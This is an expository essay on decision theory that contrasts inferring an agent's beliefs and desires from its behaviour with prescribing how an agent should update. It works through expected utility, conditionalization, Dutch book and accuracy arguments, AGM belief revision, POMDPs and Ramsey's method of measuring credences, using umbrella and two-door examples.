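# Inferring What an Observed Agent Believes and Wants, Compared with Prescribing How an Agent Should Update

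## Two questions about an agent's beliefs and desires

Decision theorists, philosophers of action and logicians who study belief all work on how an agent's beliefs and desires relate to its actions. Some start from the beliefs and desires and ask what the agent ought to believe next and what it ought to do. Others start from the agent's actions and try to infer the beliefs and desires behind them.

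A woman about to go for a long walk sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella. A man watching her can ask what she believes about the weather and what she wants from her walk. A prescriptive theorist asks what she should believe after seeing the clouds, and whether she should then take the umbrella.

The prescriptive theorist starts from the woman's mental state, meaning her beliefs and desires, before she looked up: how likely she thought rain was, how much she minds getting wet, and how much she minds carrying things. The theorist then adds the sight of the dark cloud and works out what she should now believe and what she should do given that belief. Any mistake is the woman's. She makes a mistake if the cloud leaves her more confident of a dry day for no good reason, or if she thinks rain nearly certain, hates being wet, hardly notices the weight of an umbrella, and still leaves it behind.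 She doesn't make a mistake if she sensibly takes the umbrella and the sky then clears.

The man across the street starts from the woman's act, and usually from some idea of what she saw or heard beforehand, and tries to infer the mental state that the prescriptive theorist took for granted. If he says that she expects rain when she is in fact returning the umbrella to a neighbour, the mistake is his, and her conduct is faultless. If she expects rain because her horoscope promised it, her belief is badly founded, but his report that she expects rain is still correct.

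The observer also needs a rationality assumption, a premise about how beliefs and desires produce acts. Without one, the umbrella is compatible with any mental state. Most observers assume, roughly, that people do what would serve their desires if their beliefs were true.

### Agents, beliefs and desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines an agent as an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act. It reports the standard view that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what the agent does on a given occasion, and adds that some philosophers dispute this.

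An agent's behaviour is what an observer can record of it, such as the woman taking her umbrella this morning and, in some studies, what she said. Her policy is what she would do after every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences that will never occur. It covers what she would do after dark cloud, after dark cloud followed by a cheerful forecast, and after a clear sky and a neighbour's warning, but one morning's behaviour shows her response to only one such sequence.

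Theorists represent beliefs in two main ways. Logicians who study belief revision, the change of beliefs under new information, usually treat them as a set of accepted sentences. In *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, Nittka and Booth (2008) always take an agent's belief set to be Cn(S), the set of all logical consequences of some set of sentences S. If the woman accepts "the cloud is dark" and "if the cloud is dark, it will rain", then "it will rain" is in her belief set, even if she has not drawn that conclusion. Acceptance has no degrees, so if her beliefs are consistent, she accepts a sentence, accepts its negation, or accepts neither.

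Decision theorists mostly want to represent how strongly an agent believes something, so they use credences. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for no confidence to 1 for certainty. If a woman's credences obey the laws of probability and she has credence 0.6 that it will rain, she has credence 0.4 that it won't.

A mismatch with the world is a reason to change a belief, but not a desire. Petersson, who defends explaining action by belief and desire alone, compares beliefs to maps, which people should correct to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. If the afternoon stays dry, the woman should give up her belief that it would rain, but getting soaked gives her no such reason to stop wanting to be dry.

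Neither a belief nor a desire produces the act alone. McGinn points out in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, using the same example, that a desire to stay dry will not lead anyone to take an umbrella unless they also believe that umbrellas keep people dry. Nor will that belief lead someone to take one if they want to get soaked. An observer therefore has to infer both the belief and the desire from the same evidence.

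Decision theorists also represent the strength of a desire with a number, called a utility. The more the agent wants an outcome, the higher its utility. The term does not imply selfishness. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners assigns a higher utility to the gift.

### Expected utility

The usual rule for combining credences and utilities is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, one lists the possible states of the world, multiplies the agent's credence in each by the utility of what the act would lead to in that state, and adds up the results:

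EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A, s)

Here p(s) is the credence in state s, and u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome of act A in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives figures for the umbrella example. The woman's choice doesn't affect the weather, so the same credences apply to both acts.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
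|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, so she should take it.

If the utilities are instead 2 for getting wet, 4 for being dry and encumbered, and 8 for being dry and unencumbered, she ranks the outcomes exactly as before. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The order of her desires is therefore not enough to settle what she should do. It also matters where the middle outcome lies between the worst and the best. Carrying the umbrella is halfway up that scale in the table, but only a third of the way up with the new utilities. The units and the zero point are conventions that don't affect the choice. Doubling every utility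 in the table and adding 20 gives 30 for taking the umbrella and 28 for leaving it, so she should still take it.

Since only the place of the middle outcome matters, two numbers describe the problem. Let p be the woman's credence in rain, and let m be the value she gives to carrying the umbrella, on a scale where getting wet is 0 and being dry and unencumbered is 1. Taking the umbrella is worth m and leaving it is worth 1 − p, so taking it is better when p + m is greater than 1.

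The prescriptive theorist uses p and m to work out which act the woman should choose, whereas the observer sees her act and tries to infer p and m. If he assumes that she maximises expected utility, he can infer from her taking the umbrella only that p + m is at least 1. She may be nearly sure of rain and find umbrellas a great nuisance (p = 0.9, m = 0.2), or she may think rain unlikely and hardly mind carrying one (p = 0.3, m = 0.8). If he learned from another source that her credence in rain is 0.6, he could conclude that m is at least 0.4.

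### What "prescriptive" and "descriptive" mean

Authors use conflicting names for these two questions. Decision theorists have long contrasted the normative, or how people should choose, with the descriptive, or how they do choose. In 1988, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky divided the "should" question further in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*. They used "normative" for how idealised, perfectly rational people should think and act, and "prescriptive" for how to help real people, with their limited attention and their regrets, choose better. They proposed a separate test for each kind of model: a descriptive model should match the choices people make, a normative model should give an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model should help people decide, so evidence against a model of one kind need not count against a model of another.

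Their best illustration is a study by McNeil and colleagues, who asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it and 38 are alive after five years. All 100 live through treatment B, but only 26 are alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as survivors, 37 per cent of the subjects preferred B, compared with 61 per cent when they gave the same figures as deaths. A descriptive theorist has to explain this difference. Under the usual normative theories, the wording should not affect the choice, since the information is the same in both versions. A prescriptive analyst advising a patient has to choose a wording, knowing that it may influence the answer.

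The man across the street does not clearly fit this scheme. A descriptive model, in Bell and colleagues' sense, can pass its test by matching people's choices without any account of their beliefs.

In *Decision Theory*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, the philosopher Lara Buchak separates normative, interpretive and descriptive uses of decision theory. The interpretive theorist wants to discover an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences. Buchak traces this use to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by inferring them from preferences among gambles, without knowing in advance what the person valued. Donald Davidson later gave the name "radical interpretation" to working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from her behaviour. In 1974 David Lewis made explicit the premise that links behaviour to beliefs and desires, which is that rational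 agents act to maximise expected utility given their beliefs and desires.

Buchak's own umbrella case separates the three uses well. Someone generally takes an umbrella when the forecast puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent or more, but one day leaves it at home despite thinking rain almost certain. A normative theorist says the person chose wrongly that day. An interpretive theorist looks at the whole pattern of choices, finds the nearest set of preferences that fits expected utility theory, and infers the person's beliefs and desires from it. Here the theorist concludes that the person finds an umbrella only a moderate burden compared with getting wet, and attributes the lapse to carelessness, confusion or weakness of will. A descriptive theorist in Buchak's sense, typically a psychologist or an economist, wants a model that predicts such lapses if they are regular, and will give up expected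 utility theory to get one.

All this assumes that there are beliefs and desires to find. Bell and colleagues are sceptical, calling it a "Platonic myth" that probabilities and utilities exist deep down in a person for an analyst to uncover. They think analyst and client have to construct the numbers, one hypothetical comparison at a time, because real people do not choose coherently enough for anyone to infer the numbers from their past choices. Buchak concedes that the interpretive project would fail if people turned out to have no beliefs and desires independent of how the options are presented to them. The lung cancer figures are some evidence of this, but they are stronger evidence against exact numbers than against rough descriptions of what an agent believes and wants. The woman may expect rain even if no exact probability, such as 0.6, describes her belief.

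From here on, "descriptive theory" means Buchak's interpretive kind of theory, which an observer uses to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour. It does not mean the psychology of biases. "Prescriptive theory" means a theory of how an agent ought to change its mental state and act, given its current mental state. Bell and colleagues and Buchak would all call such a theory normative.

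Belief revision researchers distinguish between a first-person and a third-person perspective. In a doctoral thesis, Nittka (2017) says that belief revision traditionally takes the first-person perspective, which concerns what an agent should believe, given its initial state and a new piece of information. The third-person perspective, which Nittka says has received much less attention, concerns what another agent does believe. In a short summary of the work, Nittka and Booth list what an observer taking this perspective wants to know: which pieces of information the agent accepted, what it believed before the observation began, what else it believed during the observation, and what it will believe after hearing something further.

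| Question | Name here | Bell and colleagues | Buchak | Belief revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How ought an agent to change its mental state and act? | prescriptive | normative | normative | first-person |
| What does this agent believe and want, given its behaviour? | descriptive | no separate name | interpretive | third-person |
| How do people in fact judge and choose, biases included? | psychology of choice | descriptive | descriptive | no separate name |
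| How can an adviser help real people to choose better? | decision aid | prescriptive | no separate name | no separate name |

The labels "first-person" and "third-person" can mislead, because an outsider may also ask the prescriptive question. In *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma distinguishes using expected utility to guide one's own choice from using it to judge whether someone else acted rationally. A neighbour who thinks the woman is silly to carry an umbrella is an outside observer making a claim about what she ought to do. Thoma adds that the theory could be a sound standard for such judgements but a poor guide to action, if most people are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb.

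The two kinds of theory appear to conflict, since the observer assumes that agents are rational while the prescriptive theorist asks whether they are. Buchak answers that the observer need only assume that an agent is more or less rational, which leaves room for lapses. But the observer still needs a standard of rationality, and takes it from prescriptive theory. If expected utility turned out to be the wrong standard, observers who rely on it would also have to change their method.

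Prescriptive theorists also depend on interpretation, at least when they want to say more than that something has gone wrong. Buchak adapts an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A buyer will add $200 to the price of a new car for a radio, but would not pay $200 to have one installed in a car that came without it. These preferences conflict, but to say which of them is out of line with what the buyer wants, a theorist first has to find out how much the buyer wants a radio. Suppose that the buyer's other choices suggest that the buyer prefers the $200 to the radio. Then refusing the extra charge at the dealer's would bring the buyer's choices into line with existing desires. To become consistent while still paying the charge, the buyer would have to come to want the radio more.

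## How an agent should update its beliefs and act on them

The expected utility rule takes the woman's credence in rain as given and picks out an act. It leaves open how she should have reached that credence when she looked up and saw the clouds. Most decision theorists fill the gap with conditionalization. On learning something for certain, an agent should set its new credence in each proposition to its old credence in that proposition on the supposition that what it has learned is true. If c is the old credence function, E the evidence and c′ the new credence function, then

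c′(X) = c(X | E) = c(X & E) / c(E), provided that c(E) > 0

In effect, the agent drops every possibility that E rules out and scales up its credences in the rest proportionally so that they sum to 1. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) distinguishes three versions of the rule, which concern how an agent actually changes its credences, how it is disposed to change them, and how it plans to change them. The main arguments for conditionalization directly support the versions about plans and dispositions, but they support the version about actual changes only with further premises.

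### Two doors

A prize is behind door A or door B, and a contestant thinks the two are equally likely. She listens, and what she hears points to the correct door with probability 0.85, wherever the prize is. She must then open a door or walk away. Opening the correct door gives her a payoff of +1, opening the wrong door gives −10, and walking away gives 0.

Before she hears anything, opening either door is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. Suppose the first hearing points to A. Her prior credence was 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 that the prize is behind A and the hearing points to A, and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 that the prize is behind B and the hearing points to A. Conditionalizing gives her a credence of 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85 that the prize is behind A. Opening A is now worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−10) = −0.65, so she should walk away even though she is fairly confident where the prize is.

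If a second, independent hearing also points to A, her credence in A rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening A then has an expected value of about +0.67, so she should open it. If the second hearing points to B, she is back at even odds. In general, with credence q in A, opening A beats walking away when q − 10(1 − q) > 0, or q > 10/11 (about 0.91).

Like the woman with the umbrella, the contestant can go wrong in her choice or in her beliefs. Suppose she overreacts to the first hearing and raises her credence to 0.95. She then values opening A at 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45, so her choice fits her new credence and the mistake is in the update. By the credences she had before listening, a plan to react like that and open the door is worth −0.65, which is worse than a plan to walk away. Pettigrew cites a general theorem behind this comparison, from Savage, Good and Brown. It states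 that, whatever decision the agent will face, no plan that assigns one response to each piece of evidence has a higher expected utility, by her prior credences, than the plan to conditionalize.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the agent makes some of the bets before learning something and some afterwards. According to *Dutch book arguments and consistency*, Paul Teller gave the first diachronic Dutch book argument for conditionalization in 1973 and attributed it to David Lewis.

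1. An agent with credence p in a proposition considers p × $100 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and will buy or sell at that price.
2. If the agent has a definite plan for updating other than conditionalization, a bookmaker who knows the plan can offer bets, each fair by the agent's credences at the time, that together lose money whatever happens. If the agent plans to conditionalize, he cannot.
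3. It is irrational to have a plan that would guarantee a loss if followed, when another plan would not.

The second premise is a theorem, which bets with the contestant who plans to jump to 0.95 can illustrate. Before she listens, she sells the bookmaker a ticket for $85 that pays $100 if the prize is behind A. They agree to cancel the sale if the hearing points to B. The price is fair because her credence in A, given a hearing that points to A, is 0.85. If the hearing points to A, he sells her an identical ticket for $95, which is fair by her new credence of 0.95. The tickets cancel out, and she has lost $10. A side bet at even odds on the hearing spreads this loss over both cases, so she loses money whichever way the hearing points.

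| | Hearing points to A | Hearing points to B |
|---|---|---|
| She sells the first ticket | +$85 | cancelled |
| She buys an identical ticket | −$95 | no offer |
| Side bet on the hearing | +$5 | −$5 |
| Total, wherever the prize is | −$5 | −$5 |

Had she planned to move to a credence below 0.85, the bookmaker would have swapped buying and selling.

Few people meet such a bookmaker, and Schwarz asks why the mere possibility of a sure loss should matter to rationality. A defender can answer that the loss only reveals a conflict in the contestant's attitudes, since she values the same ticket, in the same circumstances, at both $85 and $95. But one value comes from her present credences and the other from her later ones, and it is not obvious that the two must always agree.

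That doubt leads to the most serious objection, that arguments of this form would also prove false principles. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* reports that a similar argument can be given for the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that someone who is sure of having a certain credence later should have it now. Yet a man who knows that in a year he will have forgotten today's breakfast has no reason to be less sure of it today. Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to separate sound Dutch books from misleading ones, and the argument for conditionalization passes it. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test because it sets too high a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. If no such test succeeds, a guaranteed loss is not enough to show that a plan is irrational.

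The argument also does not apply to an agent who has no plan for updating. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* acknowledges that an agent who picks new credences after learning something, by whatever method, is not open to a Dutch book. The bookmaker would have to know in advance how the agent will respond.

Pettigrew extends this point to plans that allow more than one response. A meteorologist knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Her credences are 60 per cent for Panama City and 20 per cent for Pensacola, both in Florida, and 15 per cent for Mobile and 5 per cent for Biloxi, both outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalization requires credences of 75 per cent for Panama City and 25 per cent for Pensacola. Suppose her plan instead permits either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20, and permits the same two splits between Mobile and Biloxi if the hurricane hit outside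 Florida. The plan never permits the credences that conditionalization requires, but no bookmaker can exploit it, because her prior credences are a weighted average of the credences she might end up with. For Panama City, 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 60. Pettigrew proves that, without the premise that plans must fix a single response, the Dutch book argument shows only that an agent who updates must become certain of the evidence. That premise needs its own defence, and Bayesians who let people start from almost any coherent credences will find it hard to defend.

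### The accuracy argument

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) ask which way of updating an agent can reasonably expect to lead to good beliefs, without appealing to betting. Their argument needs a measure of how good a credence in a proposition is, given whether the proposition is true. One common measure, the Brier score, penalizes a credence q by (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and by q² if it is false.

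The first premise is that the measure is strictly proper, meaning that an agent's own credence always has a better expected score, calculated with that credence, than any other. The Brier score is strictly proper. For an agent with credence 0.85 in A, for example, the expected penalty for holding credence q is 0.85(1 − q)² + 0.15q², which is lowest at q = 0.85, where it is 0.1275, and rises to 0.1375 at q = 0.95. The second premise is that an agent should choose the updating plan with the best expected score by its prior credences. The third is that the agent will learn which one of a list of mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive propositions is true, and that its plan must give the same response wherever the evidence is the same.

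Given these premises, the plans with the best expected score are exactly the plans to conditionalize. To see why, take the expected score of a plan and group the possible worlds by the evidence the agent would receive in them. If R(E) is the credence function the plan assigns to evidence E, the expected score is

Σ c(E) × [ Σ c(w | E) × score of R(E) in w ]

where the outer sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence and the inner sum over the worlds w in which E is true. The expression in square brackets is the expected score of R(E), calculated with the credences c(· | E). Strict propriety makes it best when R(E) is c(· | E), and since the agent can choose each response separately, the whole sum is best when every response is the conditionalized one.

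Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, objects to the third premise. The proof treats "E is true" and "the agent learns E" as interchangeable, which is valid only if the agent is certain that it will learn E if and only if E is true. In Schoenfield's example, someone about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but thinks it may be raining there without the radio reporting it.

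Suppose the listener starts with credence 0.5 that it is raining in Singapore. The radio mentions rain there half the time when it occurs and never reports it falsely. If the radio doesn't mention rain and this silence counts as learning nothing, conditionalizing on what the listener learned leaves the credence at 0.5. But silence is more likely when Singapore is dry. Conditionalizing on having learned nothing gives 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, and this plan has the better expected Brier score, 0.167 against 0.188. Schoenfield proves that, in general, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on having learned P. This agrees with conditionalizing on P only under the restriction that Greaves and Wallace impose.

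A defender may reply that the listener's real evidence was about experience, such as having heard no report of rain. Schoenfield answers that a listener may fail to notice a reporter's accent or a pause between words. The defender's reply saves the original result only if every rational agent is certain in advance that it will notice each feature of experience it might learn about, and that it will learn nothing else directly. The Dutch book argument has the same weakness. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that its theorem also requires the things an agent might learn to be mutually exclusive.

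The contestant's case meets the restriction as long as every hearing points to one door and she can't fail to notice which one. She also conditionalizes on "the hearing pointed to A". Conditionalizing on "the prize is behind A" would have made her certain after a single hearing. So Schoenfield's objection is more a correction to what an agent should conditionalize on than a reason to give up conditionalizing.

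The second premise can also be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports that Campbell-Moore and Salow replaced expected utility with Buchak's rule for agents who give extra weight to risk, adjusted strict propriety to match, and derived a different norm for planning how to update. Plans that permit several responses, such as the meteorologist's, are a problem for this argument too. Pettigrew finds that the argument can exclude them if they are scored one way, but not if they are scored another way that is also open to the agent.

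Sometimes an agent gets new evidence but has no proposition to conditionalize on, because the evidence makes it certain of none. For example, the contestant might hear a faint noise and end up 70 per cent sure that it pointed to A. Richard Jeffrey proposed weighting her old conditional credences by her new credences in what she heard, which gives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64 for a prize behind A. The accuracy argument does not extend easily to Jeffrey's rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leitgeb and Pettigrew had the agent pick the credences with the best expected accuracy among those that fit the new evidence, and with the Brier score this produced a different rule from Jeffrey's.

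### Revising a set of accepted sentences

Conditionalization does not specify what an agent should believe after learning something to which it gave credence 0. An agent that only conditionalizes also cannot give up a certainty, because its credence in anything it has conditionalized on stays at 1, as an exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks readers to show. Logicians who represent beliefs as accepted sentences treat correcting mistaken beliefs as the central case. Their standard account is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

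Let K be an agent's belief set and E a new sentence. K + E is the result of adding E to K and drawing all the consequences, even if they are contradictory. The AGM postulates are conditions on K ∗ E, the result of revising K by E.

| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ E contains all its logical consequences | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | E is in K ∗ E | The agent accepts the new sentence |
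| Inclusion | K ∗ E ⊆ K + E | It accepts nothing beyond what its old beliefs and E imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬E is not in K, then K + E ⊆ K ∗ E | If E is compatible with its beliefs, it gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If E is consistent, so is K ∗ E | It does not end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If E and F are logically equivalent, K ∗ E = K ∗ F | The wording of the news makes no difference |
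| Superexpansion | K ∗ (E & F) ⊆ (K ∗ E) + F | Revising by E and F together yields nothing beyond revising by E and then adding F |
| Subexpansion | If ¬F is not in K ∗ E, then (K ∗ E) + F ⊆ K ∗ (E & F) | If F is compatible with the beliefs revised by E, revising by both yields everything that revising by E and adding F would |

Suppose the woman with the umbrella accepts "the cloud is dark" and "if the cloud is dark, it will rain today", and therefore "it will rain today". If she now hears that her bus is late, and she had no opinion about that before, she adds that sentence and keeps everything else. But if she hears from a forecaster that it will not rain today, Success requires her to accept it. Consistency then requires her to give up "it will rain today" and at least one of the two sentences that implied it. She may decide that the cloud is not really dark or that dark clouds don't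 always bring rain, and either revision can satisfy the postulates.

To choose between them, she needs to rank how readily she would give up each belief, or how plausible she finds the alternatives. *Iterated Belief Change*, by Hunter and Delgrande, uses distances between possible states of the world. After receiving news, the agent considers possible only the states that are compatible with it and lie closest to some state the agent previously thought possible. If distance is the number of basic facts on which two states differ, "dark and dry" is one fact away from the woman's original "dark and rainy", and "dry and not dark" is two away. She therefore keeps her belief about the cloud and gives up the one linking dark clouds to rain.

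The AGM theory and conditionalization agree where both apply. If an agent conditionalizes on something to which it gave a positive credence, it is then certain of exactly the propositions it gets by adding the evidence to its old certainties, as Inclusion and Vacuity require. The AGM theory also covers surprises that conditionalization cannot handle, but it cannot represent evidence that builds up by degrees. It represents only whether the contestant accepts that the prize is behind A, so it leaves out her move from 0.85 to 0.97, on which her whole decision depends.

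### Learning about a fixed world and about a changed one

The day was going to be dry all along, and the forecaster's news corrected the woman's belief about it. Logicians call this kind of change revision. They use "update" for changing beliefs that are out of date because the world has changed, which is a narrower sense of the word than elsewhere in decision theory. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave update its own set of postulates, in work that Hunter and Delgrande cite as one standard approach.

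The same sentence can lead to different conclusions in revision and in update. Suppose a man believes that exactly one of his two windows, the kitchen window or the bedroom window, is open. If a neighbour looks in and tells him that the kitchen window is open, he should revise his beliefs and conclude that the bedroom window is shut. If the neighbour instead makes sure that the kitchen window is open, opening it if necessary, the man should update his beliefs. The bedroom window is shut if the kitchen window was already open, and open if it wasn't, so he should now believe that the kitchen window is open and have no opinion about the bedroom window.

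The agent updates its beliefs by taking each state it thought possible, working out what the change would turn that state into, and collecting the results. It revises its beliefs by comparing the possible states as a whole with the new information and keeping the closest ones.

Many cases require both update and revision, and Hunter and Delgrande show that doing one after the other can lead to the wrong conclusion. In their example, an agent believes it is holding white litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in a base, and dips it into a beaker of unknown contents. After updating on the dip, the agent expects the paper to be red or blue, but it sees that the paper is still white. If it revises only its latest beliefs, by moving to the closest states in which the paper is white, it concludes that the litmus paper stayed white in the beaker, which it knows to be impossible. It should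 instead conclude that the paper was never litmus paper.

Hunter and Delgrande trace the observation back to the starting states from which dipping would leave the paper white. They revise the agent's original beliefs to fit those states, and only then update them to account for the dip. As a result, the agent believes that the paper is ordinary, but has no opinion on whether the beaker holds an acid. So an agent in a changing world sometimes has to revise its beliefs about the past before it can form a correct belief about the present.

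### Partially observable Markov decision processes

Computer scientists combine change, observation and choice in the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent performs an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). It also gains or loses some utility, depending on the state and the action. The agent's belief state b is a credence function over the possible states. After action a and observation o, the new belief state is

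b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | b, a)

where the sum runs over the old states s. P(o | b, a) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new credences sum to 1. The sum carries the agent's credences forward through the change, as in updating for a changed world. Multiplying by the probability of the observation and dividing by P(o | b, a) is conditionalization on what the agent then observes.

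When the contestant listens, the prize stays where it is, so the sum changes nothing and the formula gives 0.85 and then 0.97, as before. Suppose instead that the prize switches doors between the two hearings with probability 0.4. After the first hearing points to A, her credence of 0.85 falls to 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.57 before she listens again. A second hearing that points to A raises it to only about 0.88. Opening A is then worth about −0.29, so she should walk away, even though the same two hearings justified opening A when the prize did not move.

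Listening can itself be one of the actions. In the example where the prize stays put, the contestant can decide after one hearing whether to listen again. Opening A at once is worth −0.65 and walking away is worth 0. A second hearing has a 0.745 chance of agreeing with the first. If it agrees, she can open A for an expected payoff of about +0.67, and if it doesn't, she can walk away. Listening again is therefore worth about 0.50, and she should do it unless the penalty for listening is larger than that. A solution to a POMDP is a policy covering all such choices. The policy can depend on the belief state alone, because the belief state sums up everything in the history that matters to the future.

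With 100 possible states at each of ten moments, there are 100¹⁰ possible histories, too many for an agent to store a credence for each. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, modellers therefore assume that each state depends only on the one before it, that evidence bears directly only on the present state, and that the value of a history is a discounted sum of the values of its states. These are considerable simplifications, but exact calculation is still usually infeasible, so many systems approximate or look only a few steps ahead.

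### The starting state and the desires

The example stipulated that the contestant began at even odds. Someone who began with credence 0.9 that the prize was behind A would have reached 0.98 after one hearing pointing to A, and should have opened the door at once. Both contestants conditionalize perfectly, but the first walks away and the second opens the door because their starting credences differ. Pettigrew notes that subjective Bayesians allow many different starting credences but are strict about how an agent updates them. Some philosophers want to restrict the starting credences too. Under one proposal, the Principle of Indifference, an agent without evidence should give every possible state the same credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Pettigrew that the principle follows if agents should minimise their worst possible inaccuracy, but adds that many consider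 so much caution extreme. The other theories also take their starting points as given. The AGM theory starts with a belief set and a ranking, and a POMDP starts with an initial belief state.

An agent's basic desires usually stay fixed as it updates its beliefs, while the values of its acts and any desires that depend on its beliefs change. The contestant had good reason not to open A before she listened and good reason to open it after two hearings, but the values she assigned to the outcomes stayed at 1, −10 and 0. If her value for opening a wrong door had changed from −10 to −5, opening A after a single hearing would have been worth +0.10, and she should have opened it. An observer could easily mistake that change of desire for a change of belief. Conditionalization and expected utility provide no way to judge whether the change from −10 to −5 was reasonable. *Belief, Desire, and Rational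 Choice* lists as open questions whether some basic desires are irrational and whether there should be constraints on how they change over time.

Proposals about intentions are more definite. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* proposes that an agent can carry out an intention without reconsidering its options until it receives surprising information or its basic values change. For example, a contestant who decided beforehand to open a door only after two agreeing hearings need not recalculate after the first. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, proposed that intentions should also be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and that an agent who intends an end should form intentions about the means in time to achieve it.

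## Deriving credences and utilities from preferences

When the woman took her umbrella, the man across the street could infer only that p + m was at least 1, where p was her credence in rain and m the value she gave to carrying an umbrella. He could not work out either number without knowing the other, and he would learn nothing more from seeing her make the same choice again.

An observer can use a representation theorem to infer an agent's credences and utilities from its preferences, without knowing any credence or utility beforehand. Such a theorem shows that if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some credence function and some utility function describe the agent as preferring whatever has the higher expected utility. Most of these theorems also establish how many such pairs of functions there are. The observer needs to know a great many preferences, including preferences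 among gambles that nobody has offered.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey sketched the first theorem of this kind in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He thought the term "degree of belief" had no precise meaning until someone specified how to measure it. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure, since people feel almost nothing about things they take for granted. His remarks are brief, but Elliott (2017) reconstructs the procedure in detail in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*.

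Ramsey assumed that people act to maximise expected utility. He knew this was false as general psychology, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which engineers still find useful. On Elliott's reading, Ramsey needed the assumption to hold only for preferences that a person forms after conscious thought, while sober and not in distress.

The observer starts by finding out how the agent ranks outcomes and gambles. He then looks for a proposition N that she believes to degree one half. Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B, but is indifferent between "A if N is true, B if not" and "B if N is true, A if not". If q is her credence in N, then

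q · u(A) + (1 − q) · u(B) = q · u(B) + (1 − q) · u(A)

which rearranges to (2q − 1)(u(A) − u(B)) = 0. She prefers A to B, so the second bracket is not zero, and q must be one half. The observer has found one of her credences knowing only which of two outcomes she prefers.

This works only if she does not care whether N is true, apart from what she wins by it. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral, and rain is not one of them. Suppose a picnic is worth 8 to her on a dry day and nothing in the rain, a film is worth 4 in any weather, and her credence in rain is one half. Then "picnic if dry, film if it rains" is worth 6 to her, and "film if dry, picnic if it rains" is worth 2. An observer who overlooked her feelings about wet picnics would conclude that she expects a dry day. He can't avoid the problem by making the prize "a picnic in dry weather", because in one of the two gambles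 she would then win a dry picnic if it rains, which is impossible.

The observer can use N to compare differences in the agent's utilities. If the agent is indifferent between "A if N, D if not" and "B if N, C if not", her equal credences in N and not-N cancel, leaving u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). So going from B to A adds as much utility for her as going from D to C.

The observer can now build a utility scale. He assigns 10 to the best of the three outcomes and 0 to the worst. These numbers are arbitrary, like the two fixed points on a thermometer. An outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as an even gamble between the best and the worst has utility 5. One that she finds as good as an even gamble between that outcome and the best has utility 7.5, and halving the intervals further gives outcomes at 6.25, 6.875, 7.19 and 7.03. If she ranks the middle outcome between those at 6.875 and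 7.03, its utility is about 7. The observer needs an outcome at every halfway point, and Ramsey assumed that there were enough of them.

Finally, he reads her other credences off her bets. Suppose she is indifferent between having the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome if p is true and the worst if it is false. With utilities of 10, 7 and 0, and c(p) for her credence in p,

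7 = 10 · c(p) + 0 · (1 − c(p)), so c(p) = 0.7

In general, the credence is the difference in utility between the middle and worst outcomes, divided by the difference between the best and worst. Changing the units or the zero point of the utility scale does not change this ratio. The proposition p need not be ethically neutral, as long as the utility of each prize already accounts for whether p is true.

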